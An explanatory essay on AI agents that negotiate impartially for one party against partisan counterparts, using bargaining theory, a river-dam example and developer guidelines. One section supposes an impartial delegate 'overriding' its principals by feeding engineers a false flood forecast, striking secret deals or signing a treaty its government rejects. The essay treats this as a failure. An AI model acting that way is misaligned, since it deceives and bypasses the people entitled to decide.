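# Impartial AI delegates in negotiation with partisan counterparts

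## What an impartial delegate is, and the two ways it can fail

An impartial delegate is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that negotiates for one party but gives equal weight to the welfare of everyone the agreement affects, including the opposing party. Most negotiators are partisan, meaning they seek the best terms for the party they represent. People, firms and governments are starting to use AI agents to negotiate, and an impartial agent will often face a partisan one. The worry is that the partisan side may exploit the impartial delegate's goodwill, or that the impartial delegate may work out which agreement would be best for everyone and then secure it by bypassing people who would have refused.

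In a hypothetical negotiation, two states share a river, and the upstream state plans a dam. The downstream state suffers floods in spring and dry fields in late summer, and a dam could ease both if its operators timed the releases to help downstream. Without a treaty, the upstream state would run a small dam for its own turbines, worth $30 million a year to it, and the downstream farms would still yield $50 million a year. A treaty to build a low dam and run it jointly would raise those figures to $80 million and $100 million. Each government sends an AI agent to the talks with the instruction "serve your state". The downstream government then changes its agent's instruction to "serve everyone affected", while the upstream government changes nothing.

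Each state is a *principal*, a party for whom a delegate negotiates. The $30 million and $50 million make up the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. The treaty adds $50 million a year for each side, so the *surplus*, the total gain over the disagreement point, is $100 million a year. *Global welfare* is the sum of the welfare of all affected parties, including any not represented at the talks, such as fishing villages in a third country at the river's mouth. For now, we count a dollar as one unit of welfare to anyone.

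Partisan and impartial are the two ends of a scale. Leaving third parties aside, a single formula covers the delegates in between:

objective = own side's welfare + θ × other side's welfare

The *altruism weight* θ (theta) is how much the delegate values one unit of the other side's welfare relative to one unit of its own side's. The delegate is partisan at θ = 0 and impartial at θ = 1. Suppose the engineers also offer a high dam, which would add $90 million a year upstream and only $20 million downstream. The downstream delegate values the high dam at 20 + 90θ and the low one at 50 + 50θ, so it prefers the high dam once θ passes 0.75. In a dispute over cash, though, a delegate with θ = 0.5 still haggles, because it counts each dollar it hands over as a net loss of fifty cents. It is indifferent to which side has the money only at θ = 1.

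### Adding welfare or multiplying gains

"Serve everyone affected" leaves open how to combine the parties' interests. One can add up their welfare. The main alternative is *Nash welfare*, which multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point. It takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 as a solution to two-party bargaining. The two measures can rank the same deals differently (gains in millions of dollars a year):

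| Deal | Upstream gain | Downstream gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dam | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |
| High dam | 90 | 20 | 110 | 1,800 |
| High dam, upstream pays 35 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 3,025 |

The high dam scores higher than the low dam by the sum but lower by the product, because lopsided gains reduce the product, and it falls to zero if one party is no better off. This conflict disappears if the upstream state will pay compensation, since the high dam with a $35 million payment ranks first by the product and ties for first by the sum. The choice of measure therefore matters most where side payments are difficult or one side refuses to make them.

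Each measure has a weakness that the other lacks. Adding requires a common unit. If a dollar does twice as much good downstream as upstream, the sums become 150 for the low dam and 130 for the high one, which reverses their ranking. The products become 5,000 and 3,600, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Nash welfare depends on the disagreement point. Suppose the upstream state can credibly threaten to divert water if the talks fail, at a cost of $30 million to the downstream farms. This raises the downstream state's gain from either deal by $30 million, so the products become 50 × 80 = 4,000 for the low dam and 90 × 50 = 4,500 for the high one. The high dam now ranks first by Nash welfare, although neither dam has changed, while the ranking by sum stays the same. A delegate that maximizes Nash welfare therefore gives its counterpart a reason to make failure worse for the other side.

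### Concession, exploitation and overriding

Suppose both delegates agree on the high dam and dispute only the payment. The upstream agent refuses to pay anything, and the impartial delegate accepts. The downstream state gains $20 million a year when it might have gained $55 million, but the total is $110 million either way, so the delegate has not failed by its own objective. This is *mere concession*, in which the delegate's side gets a smaller share but global welfare does not fall. The downstream government may well be unhappy, but the delegate followed the instruction it was given. A partisan delegate might have held out for the low dam, lowering the total by $10 million a year, or pushed until the talks collapsed.

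*Exploitation* also requires that the counterpart profit from the delegate's impartiality and that global welfare end up lower than it would have with another kind of delegate. A lost share can reduce global welfare in three ways.

The most familiar reason to favor one side is that it is poorer, so money matters more to it. Suppose income per head is $40,000 upstream and $2,000 downstream, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person twice as rich. A dollar then does twenty times as much good downstream. The downstream side's impartial delegate should therefore fight for the $35 million almost as hard as a partisan would. It fails if it treats impartiality as a duty to be agreeable, or if the upstream agent can predict that it will accept nearly anything to save the treaty.

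A concession may also harm third parties. If the downstream state would have spent its share on treating sewage before the river reached the fishing villages, the concession harms villagers who took no part in the negotiation.

The remaining route is through incentives, because easy gains encourage further demands. If the upstream state spends $15 million on a diversion canal it has no use for, purely to frighten the other side into giving up $40 million, and the threat works, it comes out $25 million ahead and the world is $15 million poorer. Other upstream states may then try the same thing. This loss is easy to miss in a single negotiation because the proposed terms can look harmless.

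The opposite failure is *overriding*, in which the delegate gets the outcome it judges best by deceiving, bypassing or coercing parties who would not have agreed. Suppose the upstream cabinet rejects the high dam because the reservoir would flood an old burial ground. The impartial delegate still calculates that the high dam is better by $10 million a year. It could give the upstream engineers an inflated flood forecast, or make a deal with the dam's builders without telling the cabinet. It could also override its own government by signing for a dam that the government does not want.

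This is a failure partly because the delegate's figures may be wrong. A refusal is evidence that the delegate has left something out, here the burial ground. It is also a failure because the parties were entitled to refuse, even if the figures are right. Economists represent this entitlement as a *participation constraint*, the requirement that each party expects to do at least as well in the deal as without it. OpenAI raises a similar concern in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version in which the company objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model puts its own judgment in place of the person's. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences that people have overlooked and then leave the decision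 with them.

### How developers instruct delegates now

AI delegates already bargain for real people, as when Claude models traded employees' belongings in Anthropic's Project Deal, but their developers do not ask them to be impartial. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. It distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions carry weight, from people whose interests merely count. In one of its examples, Claude represents one person in a negotiation and another AI agent, possibly a second instance of Claude, represents someone else. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests".

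This is partisan conduct within limits, and the limits work differently from an altruism weight. With θ = 0.2, a large enough gain to Claude's principal would justify almost any loss to the other side, whereas a requirement of honesty rules out a lie however much the principal would gain from it. Claude may still press for the larger share within such limits. Its θ may not be exactly zero, since Askell and colleagues also want it to keep caring about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. It owes less to the opposing agent. Claude should return basic courtesy, may become suspicious if that agent turns adversarial, and should treat any instructions from it as information, not commands.

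OpenAI stays further from an impartial mandate. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. OpenAI reasons that if models chose which instructions to follow based on its view of the social good, it would become the judge of morality "at a very broad level". In October 2026, it reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

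Neither approach obviously stops a government from telling its agent to serve everyone affected. The agent would then be impartial because it was obeying its principal. Where the impartiality comes from matters when deciding who is at fault for a bad outcome.

### Control and cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) offer a framework for such cases in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They study games in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the principals and another for the agents. Their running example is a pair of self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. It is a failure of *control* if a car takes the motorway when its passenger prefers the beach road, and a failure of *cooperation* if both cars do as their passengers wish and jam the same road. Either failure can happen because the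 players want different things (alignment) or because they are not competent enough to get what they want (capabilities).

Perfect control does not prevent very bad outcomes. Suppose each of the two states on the river can either restrain its water use in a drought or overdraw. If both restrain, each gets 99. If both overdraw, each gets 1. If only one overdraws, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by overdrawing, whatever the other does, so two loyal and competent partisan delegates both overdraw, for a total of 2 out of a possible 198. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in games with just two players and two actions, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the worst and ideal outcomes.

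If the downstream delegate is impartial and its upstream counterpart overdraws, the delegate can respond with restraint, for a total of 100, or overdraw too, for a total of 2. It chooses restraint because the total is higher, although its own state gets 0. Compared with a partisan delegate, it has merely made a concession, which raises the total from 2 to 100. But a delegate that could have made its restraint conditional on the other side's might have secured the full 198, and by that comparison the upstream state has exploited the impartial delegate. Whether this counts as exploitation therefore depends on which other delegates the downstream government could really have sent.

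Where the parties' interests nearly coincide, an impartial delegate can do better still. Sourbut and colleagues show that almost all welfare can be lost even when perfectly controlled agents have almost the same preferences. The traveller's dilemma is an example. Two delegates each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both sides receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the side that named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Two partisans would each want to name one less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. An impartial delegate cares only about the total, so it can never do worse by naming 100. A partisan's best reply is 99, which gives the impartial delegate's side 97 and the partisan's side 101. The total is 198, compared with 4 between two partisans.

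An impartial delegate is itself a control failure if the downstream government wanted the best terms for its own people, because the agent's preferences then differ from its principal's, however skilled the agent is. If the government sincerely wanted everyone to do well, control is intact. A self-interested government could also deliberately pick an agent whose goals differ from its own because that changes how others respond, which is called *strategic delegation*. Sourbut and colleagues leave aside how principals react to each other's choice of agent.

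For cooperation, their measure of alignment within a group compares each agent with a hypothetical agent whose only aim is the welfare of the whole group. An impartial delegate is close to being that agent, but the measure defines the group's welfare as the average of the *agents'* payoffs, and the impartial delegate's payoff already includes the upstream state's gain. A mediator who added up the two agents' objectives would therefore count that gain twice. If one deal were worth 70 to the upstream state and 40 to the downstream state, and another were worth 95 and 5, the mediator would score them 180 and 195 and choose the second, although the first has the higher true total, 110 against 100. The downstream state, which the impartial delegate represents, would then get 5 instead of 40.

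Exploitation fits this framework as a failure of cooperation, since the agents end up with less total welfare than they could have reached. Overriding fits poorly because Sourbut and colleagues judge outcomes by the principals' welfare alone. If a delegate tricked both cabinets into building the best possible dam, there would be no loss by their measure. Counting that as a failure requires a separate test of whether the parties agreed.

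## How caring about the other side changes the split

A delegate that cares about the other side loses less by conceding, so a counterpart that knows this can ask for more. How much more depends on the altruism weight θ and on the losses from delay or failure. The two standard economic models of such a negotiation are Ariel Rubinstein's, which follows the offers one at a time, and John Nash's, which specifies the final deal without modeling the offers.

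### Two partisans divide a pie

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who must divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counterproposal. They take turns until someone accepts. In the best-known version, each round of delay multiplies the pie's value by a discount factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a pie divided one round late is worth 90% as much.

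Let s be the share a proposer keeps. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and keeps s then, which is worth δs today. So the responder accepts δs and nothing less, and the proposer has no reason to offer more:

1 − s = δs, so s = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.53 and the responder gets 0.47. They agree in the first round, and counteroffers affect the split only because either player could make one. This is the game's only *subgame perfect equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither player relies on a threat they would not carry out. As the players lose less from delay, δ approaches 1 and each player's share approaches half.

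The form of the delay cost can greatly change the split. Rubinstein also considered a version in which each player pays a fixed sum per round. The player who opens then takes the whole pie if their cost is the lower of the two.

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* sets aside the process of making offers and derives the split from four assumptions about the result. The players should not settle for a deal if another would be better for both. Players in identical positions should get the same. The result should not change if a player's gains are measured in different units, or if deals the players would not have chosen are removed. The only rule that satisfies all four assumptions is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. If two partisans get nothing when talks fail and one takes a share x, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest when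 each takes half.

We used this product earlier to measure welfare, and now we use it to predict the split. It multiplies the gains as the *delegates* value them, so an impartial delegate's gain includes whatever the other side receives.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks break down.

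### One delegate starts to care

Now one delegate has an altruism weight θ, while its counterpart remains partisan. The formula below is our own calculation, not a published result. It uses a method that *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining* (Kohler and Schlag, 2017) sets out for a wide range of objectives. Each proposer offers just enough to make the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing.

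Let s be the share the partisan keeps when it proposes. When the altruistic delegate proposes, it must give the partisan δs, for the same reason as before. When the partisan proposes, the altruistic delegate compares two values:

accept now: (1 − s) + θs = 1 − (1 − θ)s

refuse, then propose: δ[1 − (1 − θ)δs]

The partisan sets s so that the two are equal. Rearranging gives (1 − θ)(1 − δ²)s = 1 − δ, and therefore

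s = 1/((1 − θ)(1 + δ)), or the whole pie if this exceeds 1

With δ = 0.9, the partisan's share grows quickly:

| Altruism weight θ | Partisan's share if it proposes first | Partisan's share if the altruistic delegate proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The formula reaches 1 at θ = δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.474 here. At that weight, a delegate offered nothing still values the deal at 0.474, because its counterpart gets the whole pie. If it refuses, it can keep 0.1 in the next round and give away 0.9. It values that split at 0.1 + 0.474 × 0.9 = 0.526, which falls to 0.474 after a round's delay, so it gains nothing by refusing.

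A delegate with θ = 0.5 still wants money for its own side, but if the partisan made the first offer in a bargain over the dam treaty's $100 million surplus, the delegate's side would get nothing. Preferring a larger share does not help unless the delegate is also willing to accept the losses from holding out for one.

Nash's model gives nearly the same answer. If the partisan takes x, the product of the delegates' gains is x[1 − (1 − θ)x], which is largest at x = 1/(2(1 − θ)). The partisan therefore takes two thirds when θ = 0.25 and everything when θ is 0.5 or more. Rubinstein's formula approaches this split as δ approaches 1, as Binmore and colleagues' result implies.

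It is well established that caring about the other side reduces a negotiator's own share. *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) analyzes Rubinstein's bargaining game with players who may value the other player's gains (altruism) or losses (spite). In this model, a player's share falls with its own altruism and its opponent's spite, and rises with its own spite and its opponent's altruism.

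Altruism can even lead a delegate to accept less than its principal would have had without a deal. In *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, Bolle and Otto use the same θ-weighted objective to derive the smallest share a player will accept. Suppose one side would keep 0.3 of the pie's value if talks failed and the other would keep 0.1. A partisan delegate for the first side insists on at least 0.3. By Bolle and Otto's formula, a delegate with θ = 0.25 accepts as little as 0.1, a third of what its principal would have kept without a deal. Both delegates would sign such a deal, even though it violates the principal's participation constraint.

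So far the pie has been money, with a dollar worth the same to everyone. Global welfare is then 1 under every division, so the altruistic delegate's concession, however large, only transfers welfare to the other side. To find out whether impartiality can also lower global welfare, we need a case where the total depends on how the pie is divided.

### An impartial delegate that lowers total welfare

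In this example, each side's welfare is the square root of its share of the pie, so the first slice does more good than the last. A side with a quarter of the pie has welfare of 0.5, and a side with all of it has 1. Both get zero if talks fail. Total welfare is highest at an even split, where each side has √0.5 ≈ 0.707 and the total is about 1.414.

Two partisan delegates reach the split with the highest total, although neither cares about the total. Nash's product for them is √x × √(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5 because they are evenly matched.

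Now replace one of them with an impartial delegate, whose objective is the total, √x + √(1 − x), where x is still the partisan's share. The numbers below are again our own calculation:

| Partisan's share x | Partisan's objective | Impartial delegate's objective | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.837 | 1.384 | 1.16 |
| 85.4% | 0.924 | 1.307 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 0.975 | 1.198 | 1.17 |
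| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The product peaks when the partisan takes about 85% of the pie (exactly (2 + √2)/4). Welfare rises from 0.707 to 0.924 on the partisan's side and falls from 0.707 to 0.383 on the impartial delegate's side. Total welfare falls from 1.414 to 1.307, or by nearly 8%.

The delegate ranks the even split first and would propose it if its counterpart had to accept. But by its own measure, a lopsided deal is nearly as good. Suppose each round of delay reduces everyone's welfare by 10%. If the delegate accepts the 85–15 deal, it gets 1.307. If it refuses and wins an even split one round later, it gets 0.9 × 1.414 = 1.273, so refusing leaves it worse off even if it works. A partisan in the same position would refuse, because accepting would give it 0.383 and an even split in the next round would give it 0.9 × 0.707 = 0.636.

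With these objectives, Rubinstein's game leads to the same conclusion. At δ = 0.9, the partisan takes 93% if it makes the first offer and 75% if the impartial delegate does. Total welfare is 1.228 in the first case and 1.364 in the second, both below the 1.412 reached when two partisans play.

Partial altruism does less damage. In Nash's model with the same square-root welfare, against a partisan, we get:

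| Delegate's altruism weight θ | Partisan's share | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.414 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 1.404 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 1.376 |
| 1 | 85% | 1.307 |

Moving θ slightly away from 0 reduces total welfare very little, because the total changes little near an even split. But in this example, a principal who wanted the highest total would still do best to send a partisan, which is called strategic delegation. The loss occurs only when an impartial delegate negotiates with a partisan one. If both sides sent impartial delegates, the delegates would immediately agree on the even split, and the total would again be 1.414.

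### What the example depends on

An impartial delegate does worse than a partisan only if the even split is the best one, or close to it. Suppose a given share of the pie does twice as much good for the partisan's people, perhaps because they are poorer. If their share is x, their welfare is 2√x and the other side's is √(1 − x), so the total is highest when they get 80%. Two partisans still split evenly, because Nash's solution does not depend on the units of each side's welfare, and the total is 2.121. If the other side sends an impartial delegate instead, the partisan takes 95%. That is more than the best share, but the total is 2.176, which is higher than with two partisans.

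The delegate does far worse when its own people are the ones who gain twice as much. The partisan takes 72% of a pie that should mostly have gone to the delegate's side, and the total falls from 2.121 to 1.902. Because the delegate allows for its own side's greater need, it concedes less than the 85% it gave up before, but still much more than a partisan would. An impartial mandate is therefore most dangerous to global welfare when the needier side adopts it.

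Welfare must also have diminishing returns for a lopsided split to reduce the total. If we replace the square roots with the shares themselves, the partisan takes the entire pie from an impartial delegate, but the total stays at 1. The more sharply returns diminish, the more a lopsided split can reduce the total, although an impartial delegate also has more reason to resist one.

Both models assume that each side knows the other's objective. A partisan that believes its counterpart is also partisan will not ask for 85%, because it expects a refusal. This matters particularly for AI delegates, because a government that announces that its agent serves everyone tells the counterpart how much it can demand. An agent gives away the same information if the counterpart can easily test its conduct with trial offers.

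Finally, there are only two parties, and neither can go elsewhere. Altruism can become an advantage when bargainers compete for partners. Kohler and Schlag describe earlier theoretical work on three-party bargaining in which it may help because of this competition. A delegate that accepts a smaller share leaves more for the others, so they have reason to include it in a deal and leave out someone more demanding. If chance decides who makes each proposal, the most altruistic player can even end up with the most money, provided that the players are patient enough. This advantage shrinks as they become still more patient, and with perfect patience neither altruism nor spite affects how much money anyone gets.

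However, competition does not always favor altruists. Kohler and Schlag note that altruism may hurt bargainers who favor the people they care about when choosing a partner. Kohler (2012), in *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, adds that neither altruism nor spite is clearly beneficial when the choice of partner cannot be undone. Neither point applies to the two states on the river, because the downstream state cannot choose another upstream neighbor, but both could apply to a firm choosing among suppliers.

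### Why disliking inequality can protect a bargainer

The impartial delegate in the square-root example prefers equal shares but accepts very unequal ones. Other kinds of concern for equality have different effects. Economists often distinguish *envy*, a loss of utility from having the smaller share, from *guilt*, a loss from having the larger one. In Rubinstein's game, the two push a bargainer's share in opposite directions.

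Kohler gives each bargainer an envy weight α, so that someone who gets less than the other side loses α for every unit of the difference. If a bargainer with α = 0.5 is offered 15% of the pie, the difference is 0.70 and the offer is worth 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.20, which is worse than no deal. This bargainer rejects anything below a quarter of the pie, even as a final offer. An impartial delegate values the same 15% offer at 92% of the best possible outcome, so it lacks the credible threat to refuse that envy gives the other bargainer.

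The effect on the equilibrium is smaller than the effect on extreme offers. With δ = 0.9, Kohler's formula gives a selfish proposer 52.6% against a selfish responder and 50.4% against an envious one (α = 0.5). Envy can also help the side that ends up ahead, as an equally envious proposer gets 54.6% against a selfish responder. That proposer has nothing to envy in the final deal, but it would resist an uneven counteroffer, so the responder has less to gain by refusing.

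Guilt weakens the bargaining position of the person who feels it. In Kohler and Schlag's model, a bargainer with the larger share loses β (beta) for every unit of the difference between the shares. Someone who refuses a small share hopes to propose a large one for themselves in the next round. Guilt makes that large share less attractive, so refusing is worth less and the proposer can offer less. When both bargainers have the same mild guilt, the result can be more unequal than between two selfish ones. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and no envy, the proposer's share rises from 52.6% to nearly 55% as β increases from 0 towards 0.5.

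Above β = 0.5, the outcome jumps to an equal split. A bargainer who is ahead gains more from reducing the inequality than from keeping the extra pie, so neither side wants more than half. Both bargainers have strong guilt in this result, so it does not protect a guilty bargainer who meets a selfish one. Similarly, two impartial delegates split evenly, but an impartial delegate facing a partisan one does not get an even split.

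A preference for fairness helps protect a bargainer's own side if it leads the bargainer to resist unfair treatment of that side. Feng, Li and Tan (2023), in *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with Nash Bargaining Fairness Concerns*, reached a compatible result for players who compare what they get with the Nash solution instead of an equal split. A player's payoff rises with its own concern for fairness and falls with its opponent's.

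People seem to show some of this resistance when they bargain. Kohler reviews an experiment in which chance could end the bargaining after any round. In every condition, average demands were closer to an equal split than to Rubinstein's prediction. Kohler also describes later work in which some players were more patient than others. These players did exploit the advantage of moving first, but they still ended closer to an equal split than the theory predicts.

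Concern for equality may not be the whole explanation. Bolle and Otto reconsidered a 1991 experiment with δ = 0.9 in which the weaker player would get 0.04 of the pie if talks failed and the stronger player would get 0.36 or 0.64. When chance could end the talks, the splits were more equal than the theoretical prediction. When the players themselves could end them, the splits were less equal than predicted, which a taste for equality cannot explain. Bolle and Otto could fit both patterns fairly well by assuming spite, with θ between −0.7 and −1.2 for the weaker player and between −0.2 and −0.7 for the stronger. They chose these ranges to match results they already had, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. If they are right, human bargainers protect themselves through spite, which is close to the opposite of an impartial mandate.

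Spite protects a delegate's own side but lowers total welfare. In the square-root example, a delegate with θ = −0.25 secures 62% for its side against a partisan, and total welfare falls to 1.404, the same total as at θ = +0.25, where the shares are reversed. These figures assume that the parties agree. Leroch, in *Rubinstein Bargaining with Other-Regarding Preferences*, found that bargainers who value each other's payoffs negatively reach less equal outcomes, take longer to reach them and are more likely to harm each other if they have the means. Bargainers can also use a willingness to destroy value as a threat.

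Bolle and Otto conclude from their survey of theoretical work that social preferences raise a player's income only if those preferences can adapt to the situation. A delegate with a fixed θ of 1 cannot adapt. It pursues the same objective when negotiating with fellow altruists, where it does very well, and when the group includes one determined partisan.

### How far a deal can tilt

*Family Bargaining with Altruism* (Pollak, 2022) shows that altruism shrinks the set of deals that efficient bargaining could produce. Whether this reduces an altruist's risk of an extreme outcome depends on which deals are excluded.

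Pollak considers a couple who divide a fixed amount of consumption. If both are egoists, any division that uses it all is efficient, meaning that no change could make one spouse better off without making the other worse off. Suppose instead that the husband is an egoist but the wife is an altruist who would ideally keep some of the consumption and give him the rest. A division that gives her more than her ideal share is then inefficient, because both spouses would prefer a division closer to her ideal. Every division from her ideal to the one that gives him everything remains efficient, because any change would make one of them worse off.

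When only one side is altruistic, the efficient range loses only the deals that give the altruist more than she wants. In the square-root example, the impartial delegate's ideal is an even split, so the partisan's share in efficient deals narrows from 0–100% to 50–100%. The partisan therefore gets at least half the pie, while the delegate's own side may get nothing. The 85% deal is well inside this range.

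If both spouses are altruists, the range of efficient splits shrinks at both ends. Two delegates with θ = 0.5 and square-root welfare would each choose 80% for their own side, so an efficient deal gives neither side less than 20%. Two impartial delegates would both choose an even split, so that is the only efficient deal. Pollak calls this limiting case "super altruism".

These results are consistent with the earlier calculations. Pollak deliberately considers every possible disagreement point at once, and so identifies which deals could occur but doesn't predict which one will. The range of possible deals also shrinks only if the altruist's ideal is to share. A delegate with θ = 0.5 that values money linearly would keep the whole pie if it could dictate the terms, so its altruism rules out no deals, even though it may get nothing in Rubinstein's game.

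Efficiency in Pollak's sense is also a weaker standard than high global welfare. The 85–15 deal is efficient because any move back toward equality would make the partisan worse off, even though it would raise total welfare. Pollak also takes the amount to be divided as given. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism often makes people exploitable, and that family members then behave in ways that leave everyone worse off.

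A guarantee for the counterpart is most valuable when the altruist is the stronger party. Pollak's example is nineteenth-century marriage in England and the United States, where wives had few legal rights and little bargaining power. Models with selfish spouses predict that wives would have fared very badly, and Pollak argues that altruism helps explain why they often did better.

The square-root example shows how strength changes the verdict on an impartial delegate. Suppose its side can secure welfare of 0.8 without a deal, as much as 64% of the pie would provide, while the partisan's side would still get nothing. Our calculation with Nash's model gives:

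| Delegate for the stronger side | Stronger side's share | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 87% | 1.290 |
| Impartial | 26% | 1.372 |
| Impartial, but must leave its own side no worse off than without a deal | 64% | 1.400 |

The partisan delegate uses its side's strength to take the larger share, while impartiality raises total welfare. But the unrestricted impartial delegate gives away too much, leaving its principal with welfare of 0.51, compared with 0.8 without a deal. No government would knowingly approve that treaty. Holding the delegate to its own principal's participation constraint prevents this and raises total welfare further, because the delegate then has a point at which it will refuse. The stronger side still gains nothing from the deal, and its counterpart gets all of the benefit.

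## Threats, and why an impartial delegate finds it hard to refuse

A counterpart that can win a lopsided split from an impartial delegate can also deliberately worsen what happens if talks fail, so that the delegate prefers terms it would otherwise have rejected.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that bargaining strength often comes from the ability to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can insist on paying no more than $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe this. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, any higher price would cost them over $21,000 in all. The seller must then take $16,000 or keep the house.

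Sending an agent can have the same effect. If a board of directors authorizes its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent's inability to offer more is an advantage, provided the seller knows about it. A negotiator with more discretion is easier to push, since "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he repeatedly saw examples of this during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

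An AI delegate could follow its instructions at least as rigidly as the board's agent. But if it is instructed to maximize total welfare, it must accept a poor deal whenever that deal leaves the total higher than no deal would, so it cannot credibly threaten to leave.

The counterpart also has trouble making its threats credible, because carrying one out after the other side has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, described four ways to overcome this problem. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, which is easiest if it really is.

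### A threat to flood the farms

Suppose the upstream state demands some of the downstream farms' summer water. The water is worth $30 million to the farms but only $20 million upstream. If the downstream delegate refuses, the upstream state says it will empty its reservoir in a single surge. The flood would destroy $20 million of crops and $10 million of boats and nets in the fishing villages, and the upstream state would lose $5 million of electricity. The effects, in millions of dollars, are:

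| Outcome | Downstream | Villages | Upstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate yields | −30 | 0 | +20 | −10 |
| Delegate refuses, flood follows | −20 | −10 | −5 | −35 |
| Delegate refuses, no flood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the upstream state carries out its threat. The impartial delegate compares a certain loss of 10 with an expected loss of 35p, so it yields once p exceeds 10/35, or about 29%. A partisan delegate compares a certain loss of 30 with an expected loss of 20p, so it never yields, even if the flood is certain to follow.

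For delegates in between, suppose the altruism weight θ applies to both the villages and the upstream state. The delegate then yields when p exceeds (30 − 20θ)/(20 + 15θ), which is 73% at θ = 0.5. Below θ = 0.29, this threshold is above 100%, so the delegate always refuses.

The impartial delegate gives way partly because it counts the upstream state's gain, which offsets some of the loss from yielding. If the water were worth the full $30 million upstream, yielding would not lower the total at all, and the delegate would give in to a threat with even a tiny chance of being real.

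Harm to bystanders puts more pressure on the impartial delegate. It would hold out until p reached 40% if the flood spared the villages, but only until 11% if the flood did $65 million of damage there. The partisan delegate's answer is the same in every case. An upstream state that faces an impartial delegate therefore has a reason to aim its threats at people who have no part in the dispute.

A counterpart can gain leverage over an impartial delegate even by threatening to harm itself. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. A partisan householder might not care, but an impartial one would care about the injury as much as if it were their own.

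Some threats work better on a partisan delegate than on an impartial one. Suppose the upstream state wants permission to dump mining waste in the river, which would gain it $20 million but cost the downstream state $10 million and the villages $40 million. If permission is refused, the upstream state threatens to do $25 million of damage, only to the farms, at no cost to itself. A partisan delegate yields once the chance that the threat will be carried out exceeds 40%, because it ignores the villages. An impartial delegate always refuses, because the dumping would lower the total by $30 million and the threatened damage is only $25 million.

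In the flood example, a participation constraint would protect the impartial delegate's principal, because giving up the water is worse for the downstream state than the flood. But the upstream state could get around the constraint by threatening $40 million of damage to the farms. A partisan delegate would then yield too if p exceeded 75%.

### Refusal as a policy

The calculation so far treats the threat as a single event. According to the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the strongest side effect of giving in is encouraging others to make threats. An impartial delegate with foresight would count the harm from those threats too, and this can reverse its decision.

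Suppose the upstream state can bind itself to release the flood if the delegate refuses. The state gains $20 million if the delegate yields and loses $5 million otherwise, so the threat is worth making only if it thinks the delegate is more than 20% likely to yield. If the state is sure the delegate will refuse, it makes no threat and nobody loses anything. That outcome is better by the delegate's own measure than yielding, which lowers the total by $10 million each time.

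For this to work, the upstream state must learn of the policy before it binds itself, because, as Schelling stressed, obstinacy is useless if it appears only after the threatener has committed. The downstream government could publish its delegate's instructions or let the other side inspect them. However, *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that even perfect mutual prediction would not clearly favor the target. If two agents could read and simulate each other's source code, the threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but the target might just as plausibly foresee the threatener's commitment and give in.

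There must also be future threats to prevent. If the flood is certain to follow a refusal, refusing costs $25 million more than yielding. If each later threat would cost another $10 million, the refusal pays for itself once it prevents three of them. It prevents none if the two sides never meet again and nobody else hears about it. Schelling pointed out that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A developer whose model negotiates for many governments might be in a similar position, since each concession would show what other copies of the model are likely to accept.

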